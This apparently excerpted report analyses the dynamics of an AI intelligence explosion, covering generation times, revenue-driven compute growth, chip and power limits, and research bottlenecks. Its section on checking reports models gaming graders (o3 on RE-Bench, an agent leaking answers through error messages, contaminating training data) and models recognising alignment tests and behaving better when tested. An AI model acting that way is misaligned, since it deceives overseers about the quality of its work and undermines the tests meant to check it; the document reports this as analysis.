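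Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such models omit an essential factor, the generation time, which is the delay between using one AI model in research and having the next model it helped to produce. They assume instead that every tiny improvement starts helping with research at once.

If each generation lasts a year, the same A² rule takes A from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite in every year. The same is true of any rule that makes each gain finite, because only a finite number of generations can pass before any given date. It also holds if the generation time shrinks but never drops below some positive minimum.

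To reach infinity by a certain date, growth must pass through infinitely many generations before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

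Generation times must also shrink fast enough for capability to become infinite in finite time. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, ten of them take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Capability then becomes infinite even if each generation adds only one unit.

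Many growth patterns are faster than exponential but don't reach infinity in finite time. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in the first month and 20% in the second, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. After a year the measure has multiplied by 310, compared with 3.1 at a steady 10%. Continuous models can also produce such growth. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, because each learns a little from the others' work, then A grows at a rate of A × ln A. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7, 168 and 1.1 million after one, two and three units of time.

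Generation times seem very unlikely to approach zero, because training and testing a model take time. An AI system can redesign its own prompts and tools in seconds, but it will soon run out of such improvements unless the model changes too. Forethought therefore considers it plausible that the generation time falls for a while and then reaches a floor.

For example, if each generation raises capability by 20%, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, capability grows by about 44% in the first year. If generations could keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many would fit into five years. If no generation can take less than a month, the shortening stops after about 50 months. Capability then grows 20% a month, or about ninefold a year, which is exponential growth again at a much higher rate. Growth would level off later if AI approached the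 limits of its chips, data or methods.

This doesn't overturn the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether growth keeps speeding up, not whether it reaches infinity. It does mean that answering the first question doesn't answer the second. A measured loop strength above 1 would suggest that progress will accelerate for now, but whether it reaches infinity depends on an unlimited number of later generations, which we can't currently measure. The practical danger hardly depends on reaching infinity, since a decade's progress would arrive every year if AI only made research ten times as fast and kept it there.

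Some measures could reach infinity without much consequence. An agent that never failed at any task of the kind METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be slow to learn and poor at original work. The choice of scale can also create or remove an apparent acceleration. A quantity that doubles every year curves upwards on a linear scale but follows a straight line on a logarithmic one.

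### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies hold much of the missing information. To estimate r, outsiders need to know how much compute was used to train models released since 2024 and how fast each input to research (staff, experiments and the compute that agents use) has grown. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for their spending on each input, because an input's share of spending indicates how much weight to give its growth. Repeating efficiency tests at several scales would show whether new algorithms still help when compute stays fixed.

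The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain link. A company could measure it by randomly assigning models of different strengths to comparable teams. Models one ECI point apart would probably be too similar, since the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% one. At five points apart, the gains would be about 57% and 112%. The teams would need to work on whole research projects, because a trial limited to coding would miss delays in the rest of the work.

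Experiments could also vary staff and compute separately to measure how far one can replace the other. The existing evidence is too ambiguous to settle this, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting answers from two versions of its model. A cheaper approach is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would less than double progress, Trammell's objection applies.

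Forethought's 2026 paper suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and for RL with automatic grading. Burtsev would add the share of AI-generated improvements that reach the next model, and how much improvements at one company help others. These numbers are most useful when tracked over time. For instance, if the generation time stopped falling while the loop's strength kept rising, each new model would bring a larger jump, but new models would not arrive more often.

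## Revenue, chips and power: the loop through investment

Agents also help build the next model by earning money. Customers pay for the agents' work, the company spends part of the money on chips, and the chips serve customers and train the next model. The models in the previous section mostly treat chips as an outside input. If better agents bring in more revenue and the revenue buys more chips, some of the growth in chips should be modeled as part of the loop.

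Investors can speed up this loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, but they will do so only while they believe the revenue forecasts.

### Revenue and compute spending

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's rose from $386 million to $4.6 billion over the same period, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for a planned stock-market listing.

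Anthropic took some of its growth from OpenAI, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better guide to the industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in late August. At that pace, the run rate would grow more than sixfold in a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and somewhat over fourfold in 2025.

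Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled (Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Its run rate rose from just over $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters (2026), *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*) to about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

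In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Final training runs may not have kept that pace, since Kaplan reports that most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

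### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's accounts show one turn of the loop. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, up 135% in a year (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). The compute figures for 2025 below follow from the growth rates and cost ratios in the filing, and the last row assumes that the whole cost of serving is compute.

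| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | 14× |
| All compute | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4× |
| Research and other compute | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion | 5× |

(Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.)

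In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.14 on research compute for every dollar of revenue, which it could do only with investors' money. A year later it spent 40 cents. The growth in research compute is therefore:

growth in revenue × change in research's share of revenue ÷ change in the price of compute

The first two terms multiply to 14 × (0.40/1.14), or about 5. The price is less certain. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute has historically become about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, five times the money would buy seven times the compute. But rental prices rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, and after that rise the same money buys only 3.8 times as much compute.

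The next turn of the loop looks slower. At October's run rate, Anthropic would take in $81 billion a year. If it spent the same shares of revenue on compute as in the first half, $12 billion would go to serving customers and $33 billion to research and other compute. The total of $45 billion is 2.5 times the first half's annual rate, but much of this increase has already happened, since third-quarter compute spending comes to almost $40 billion a year. That spending was also nearly 60% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, if the two figures cover the same costs. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, Anthropic needs much faster revenue growth than it had this autumn, or more money from investors.

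### Customers, researchers and agents want the same chips

A chip used to serve customers isn't available for training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving. That figure is an average, so moving another dollar from research to serving would bring in as much only if customers were waiting for capacity. A company that moved all its chips to serving would also soon be selling an outdated model.

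Anthropic has mostly spent more on compute for research than for serving. By the estimates in the table, serving took 44% of its compute spending in early 2025 and 27% a year later. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $3.5 billion on serving and related costs and $8.6 billion on research and development, including salaries, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of figures that The Information obtained.

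Serving could take a smaller share partly because chips and software have become better at it. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Todd argued in the spring that Anthropic could not keep growing at its first-quarter pace because there was not enough compute, and that it could raise prices only so far.

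*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that between May and October Anthropic also agreed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 with SpaceX, which trains the competing Grok models. Anthropic's software gets more out of its mix of chips by assigning each workload to a particular kind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic, but they need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that they could put those products first.

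The companies' own agents are a third group of users. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values that use at the prices customers pay. If such agents used 1% of a company's compute, six monthly doublings would raise their share to 64%, so either this growth slows soon or the agents take compute from customers and training runs.

More productive researchers also give a company reason to buy more research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overlooked this when it credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls to less than half once the extra compute is counted. But if revenue from agents paid for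 that compute, the resulting speedup is still feedback from AI, through investment.

Some people want to use this competition for chips to slow AI down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload and move compute from capabilities research to serving customers. In its illustration, research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and the company can still earn revenue. This would be a one-off cut, so if total compute still grew fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level in about ten months unless its share fell further. Any such limit needs figures that outsiders can check, and compute allocation is one of three things that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking.

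### Chips, memory, power and buildings

The supply of chips limits how much computing power AI laboratories can buy. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's total. If a group of them held 30% of that total and increased its compute 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would hold all of it in about three and a half years. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the supply.

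The supply of AI chips can sometimes jump. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Broadcom doubled the total computing power of its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, in a single quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But a processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that feed it data, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. If memory or packaging runs short, finished processors have to wait.

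The International Energy Agency (IEA) listed memory, packaging, power equipment and delayed grid connections as limits on data centres in its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025, and AI facilities to account for three quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA expects developers will not build all of them.

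Suppose, as a rough calculation, that AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 and account for three quarters of the forecast increase. They would then use about 490 terawatt-hours in 2030, a rise of 37% a year. If chips also do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, compute can grow about 1.9-fold a year. The 100 terawatt-hours and the 40% are both assumptions, but for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chip efficiency would have to improve much faster than 40% a year.

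Construction also takes time, so companies order years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $125–150 billion to capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic is also beginning to equip its own data centres, and partners will find the land and power for them.

In Burtsev's model, the longer this delay, the more slowly a gain can grow. With R at 1.25 and a two-year wait for new data centres, a gain takes at least six years to double, four times as long as with the six-month delay in the earlier example. Companies can avoid much of that wait by placing orders based on forecasts, which is why investors' expectations matter so much to this loop.

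### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a paper with a METR co-author, calculate how slower compute growth would affect agents. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves only through experiments, which need compute too. Once growth has settled down:

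growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

- γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective training compute
- r is the return to research effort from the previous section

If γ and r are constant, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eight.

One test of whether γ is constant used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in compute but use the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, although the horizon levelled off somewhat at the top of that range.

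The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay that milestone by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Those dates are already outdated. The best models now have a horizon of about a working week, and if that horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month around the middle of 2027. OpenAI also told investors in February 2026 to expect compute costs of about $600 billion, then raised that figure to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

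There is also some doubt about the rule of proportion. The horizon's growth rose from a little over threefold a year to tenfold, and nothing in the spending figures suggests that compute growth sped up nearly as much. Large-scale RL and AI's help with research are likely reasons for the difference. The main model leaves out research labour entirely, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

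An appendix adds labour to the model. If r is 1, the weights are Greenblatt's, and labour and compute grow equally fast at first, halving only compute growth slows the horizon's growth to 64% of its old rate. A compute slowdown would therefore still slow progress, but AI researchers could make up for part of it.

### Can revenue carry the growth?

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. Anthropic's finances support this optimistic view. According to Parekh, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost all the money it had ever raised, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

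By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, more than its current revenue run rate. If compute keeps taking 55% of revenue, as it did in the first half, revenue has to grow about 46% a year from October's level to cover these commitments. Revenue grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone. But the commitments cover only what Anthropic has ordered so far, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

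OpenAI is a much better example for the sceptics. In the first quarter, it had $2.2 billion left after the cost of serving customers, which covered about a quarter of the $8.6 billion it spent on research. It now expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It held just over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, so without new funding it would run out before the end of 2027.

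Even Anthropic depends on forecasts coming true. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its main infrastructure contracts by value, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn adds that, as of June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each an investor in Anthropic, a supplier and a customer, so a loss of confidence could reduce its funding and sales at the same time.

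There are early signs that the chip shortage is easing. In December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, after rental prices had risen sharply early in the year. Cheaper compute would help companies that are still buying but hurt those that had locked in their prices with long contracts.

If Anthropic's revenue were lower than expected, its research compute might not fall at first. The company would still be paying for the chips it had reserved, and it could train models on the ones customers no longer needed. Growth in research compute would slow later, when the company ordered less compute for the following years.

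## What slows the loop: experiments, training time and checking

A laboratory with plenty of money and chips still has to test its ideas, wait for models to train, have people do the work that agents can't, and check the results. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. The public evidence is much better for some of these limits than for others.

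### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Suppose agents give a laboratory ten times as much research labour while its research compute stays the same. How much faster it works depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Good researchers need fewer trial runs because they rule out bad ideas in advance, but few companies would bet a frontier training run on an untested idea. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

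research output = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- K is research compute and L is research labour, each relative to its starting level
- γ is the weight of compute
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and fixed compute, more labour raises output as follows:

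| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2× | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Kwa used. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of research compute limits output, however many AI researchers the laboratory adds. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

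Based on 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, is estimated at 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as companies do when one input can easily replace the other.

A second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs close in size to the company's best models. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share on compute, as they would if staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

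There is some reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it changed the answer completely. However, its data problem is worse. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs, never changed. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. They call the earlier findings on σ inconclusive.

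Ho and Whitfill avoid the problem in a later estimate by assuming that σ is 1 and inferring the weights from spending. They guess that about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on compute. If compute is fixed, extra AI labour acts only through the remaining third, so every estimate of r, the return to research effort, falls to a third of its value, and all of them end up below 1. For computer vision, r falls from 1.4 to 0.47, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2.2 times as long as the last. However, spending shares are a good guide to the weights only if companies divide their budgets in the best way for research. A company that also buys chips to serve customers later will seem to need more compute for research than it does.

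Eth and Davidson reply in a 2025 report for Forethought that a fixed stock of chips can support more and more experiments. If better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a laboratory can train twice as many. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and analyse each result more thoroughly. Small runs can sometimes stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Research could also move towards prompting and the software around models, which need fewer large experiments.

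The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model shows a weakness in the first of these replies. Suppose a laboratory's research chips can do ten full-size training runs a year. If efficiency doubles, they can still do only ten, though each produces a better model. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, the laboratory gets 10,000 experiments instead of ten, but this is a one-off gain. For the number to keep rising on the same chips, AI researchers have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Methods that help only at large scale make that harder, because their advantage doesn't show up in small runs.

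### Steps that people still do

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from partly automating research, just as it limits the speedup from using teams of agents. Here, the steps people still do take the place of the sequential work. If people do 10% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research goes ten times as fast. If agents do the rest ten times as fast as people would, research goes 5.3 times as fast.

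The software entrepreneur Steve Newman used this law to argue against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research speeds up enormously within a few years. In the forecast behind it, going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take 3.4 years without AI help or extra compute. Getting from there to a superintelligent researcher would take another 19 years, and then to superintelligence in every field another 95. But AI makes research 5 times as fast at the first of these four milestones, 25 times at the second, 250 times at the third and 2,000 times at the fourth. Even if each stage kept the speed it started with, the 117 years of work would take only 1.8 years. If slow steps capped the speed-up at ten times, it would take 12 years.

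Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that such speed-ups require almost every detail of the work to get faster. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year could spend only one of those hours on work that AI didn't speed up. Model development includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and judging whether a new model feels right to use, and Newman expects some of this to resist automation. The AI 2027 team had already argued that AI could make up for slow steps by choosing much better experiments. Newman replied that this works if progress is the product of two factors, but not if it depends on many different activities.

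Commenters objected that Newman had misread the milestones. In the forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at nearly everything except vision, so few slow steps would remain once it existed. Newman agreed that his argument from Amdahl's law depended mostly on this misunderstanding. One of the forecasters accepted a different criticism, that such forecasts resemble project plans and so tend to be too optimistic. Another commenter thought Newman had neglected compute, the more important bottleneck. A billion fast copies of the best mathematicians would presumably speed up mathematics more than a thousandfold, because mathematicians need few experiments.

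The disagreement is therefore largely about how long it will take to build such a broadly capable researcher. Until then, Amdahl's law applies, but the share of work that only people can do may keep shrinking, which would raise the maximum speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from efficiency, which gives more AI research for the same compute but doesn't change that maximum. If every 1% improvement in technology cuts the human-only share by 0.5%, for example, a fourfold improvement cuts that share from 10% to 5% and raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 20 times.

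Review can take up more of researchers' time as agents improve. OpenAI reports that coding agents have made engineering labour less of a constraint in scientific software, and that the bottleneck is now validating their output, which still depends on human judgement. A researcher who used to spend 5% of the week reviewing code would need 40% to review eight times as much with the same care. Agents can do some of the reviewing, but a company may not want them to do all of it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to fully automate AI research safely.

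### Training and testing take time

An experiment that depends on a training run can't finish before the run does, however many researchers work on it. Developers rarely publish how long their runs take. Eth and Davidson estimate that pre-training the most powerful models takes several months, similar to the three to four months mentioned earlier for a large OpenAI run.

The length of a run is partly a choice:

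training time = training compute / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

The invented model needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes 69 days on 5,000 chips and 17 days on 20,000, provided communication between the chips doesn't slow them down. Companies weigh the cost of more chips against the value of finishing early. If models became outdated within weeks, companies would have good reason to accept shorter runs.

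Better methods can shorten runs too. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency cuts a two-month run to 20 days and leaves a tenfold gain to improve the model. Developers can also improve a model without repeating pre-training. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, and Cursor updates Composer about every five hours. But these updates keep the original pre-training, so they can't include a discovery that requires training a new base model.

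RL could become slower as agents take on longer tasks. If each of 1,000 training steps waits for a five-hour rollout, the run takes about seven months, even with unlimited chips. Developers can reduce the wait by starting new rollouts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from rollouts produced by slightly older versions of itself.

The whole cycle takes at least as long as the minimum time for any one stage. Suppose a cycle takes six months: two for research, three for training and one for testing. If agents made the research instant, the cycle would still take four months, so the company would complete only 1.5 times as many cycles. Also cutting training to one month would shorten the cycle to two months, half of it testing. Companies can overlap the stages by researching the next model while the current one trains. This lets them release models more often, but each discovery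 still needs a training run before it improves a model.

Testing may be hard to shorten. In November 2026, METR described a comparison of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, so testers need more realistic settings, which take longer to build. Outside reviews add more time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, more than twice the time between the releases of Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

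Slow testing holds up the research loop only if the company waits for the results before its own researchers use the model. If they start using it on the day training ends, slow testing delays the release to customers much more than it delays research.

### Passing a test and doing good work

Agents improve fastest where a machine can grade their work, because they can then make thousands of attempts without waiting for a person. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making a finished model run faster, which is easy to check, than with designing new architectures. An agent can time a program in seconds, but showing that a new architecture is better may take a large training run, so compute and time limit the checking too.

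Automatic graders can also accept bad work. The best measurement of this comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which.

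The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes on this second look, so METR measured the AI models against that figure rather than 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. They rejected changes that were poorly written, ignored the project's standards, broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

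METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models got only one attempt, while human developers usually get to revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now. Acceptance by maintainers may have been improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was not statistically significant among the best models of their time. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) adds that OpenAI had criticised the same benchmark two weeks earlier because some tests were flawed and its problems had leaked into training data.

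RL can also train a model to write code that passes the tests but that a maintainer would reject. If 60 of 100 rollouts pass the tests and a maintainer would accept only 30 of those, a grader that relies on the tests gives all 60 the same reward. Training then makes the 30 bad solutions more likely along with the good ones.

Some models also look for ways to cheat. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to game the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, compared with under 1% on a broader set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring code on RE-Bench. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a 2026 case in which an agent wrote a program that failed on purpose, so that its error messages would reveal the answers. Cheating matters especially for automated AI research because an agent told to lower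 a model's loss on a test sample could add the sample to the training data, which would improve the score without making the model better at anything else.

For work without a clear right answer, developers can ask another model to compare two responses or score one against a list of requirements. Nathan Lambert wrote in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) that language models were not much better than people at choosing between responses. A model judge is faster and cheaper than a person, but its speed doesn't help if it rewards the wrong things. The problem remained in METR's November tests, where models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers can also wait for real outcomes, such as whether users keep the model's code, but that slows the feedback.

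### Lambert's case for slower progress

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, Lambert thinks that AI is improving itself but that losses at each step will keep progress from running away. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. His doubts are about the period after 2026, a year he expected to bring a huge step forward because agents were automating engineering and would soon automate basic model research.

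Lambert argues that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Some gains are also hard to search for. When Lambert's team trained its Tülu 3 model, a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning as well.

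Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to give them useful work. One researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 tasks for them every day. OpenAI's spending figures are consistent with this. Fortune reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 a day of computing on agents by mid-August, while dprkay's reading of the same data puts the 90th percentile at $7,500. The difference could also reflect the kinds of work people do. Finally, Lambert argues that companies will not let agents control billions of dollars of compute, so people will continue to decide which large projects go ahead.

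*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists Lambert among several researchers who think autonomous agents have so far found only the easy improvements. That view fits the shallow improvements agents made in the NanoGPT contest. But the argument would fail if better models could find harder improvements as quickly as they used up the easy ones.

Some of Lambert's predictions from 2025 have not held up well. He wrote that progress would continue without an obvious acceleration, but METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. He suggested that, if he was right, the share of compute used for research would fall relative to the share used for serving customers, but at Anthropic the share used for serving fell. He also doubted that training models on known kinds of tasks would lead to discoveries, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double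 cover conjecture. However, mathematics has unusually good checkers, so the proof is little evidence against his claim that AI research is too messy to automate in the same way.

### Which limits have the best evidence

The evidence of a slowdown is strongest for checking. Blind reviews by maintainers and cases of agents gaming their graders both show that bad work can get a passing score. But nobody has measured how much checking slows research inside a frontier laboratory, where some of the most valuable work, such as making training code faster, is easy to grade.

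Evidence from Anthropic suggests that unautomated steps slow the loop. Eight times as much code seems to have made capability progress there only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, as one would expect if agents speed up some parts of research much more than others. This limit should weaken as agents learn to do more of the work, but the public figures don't show how much is left.

Training time certainly delays the loop, but there is little evidence of how short a run could become if a company prioritized speed. The limit on experiments is the least certain and could matter most, because estimates of σ differ even on whether fixed compute caps research output.
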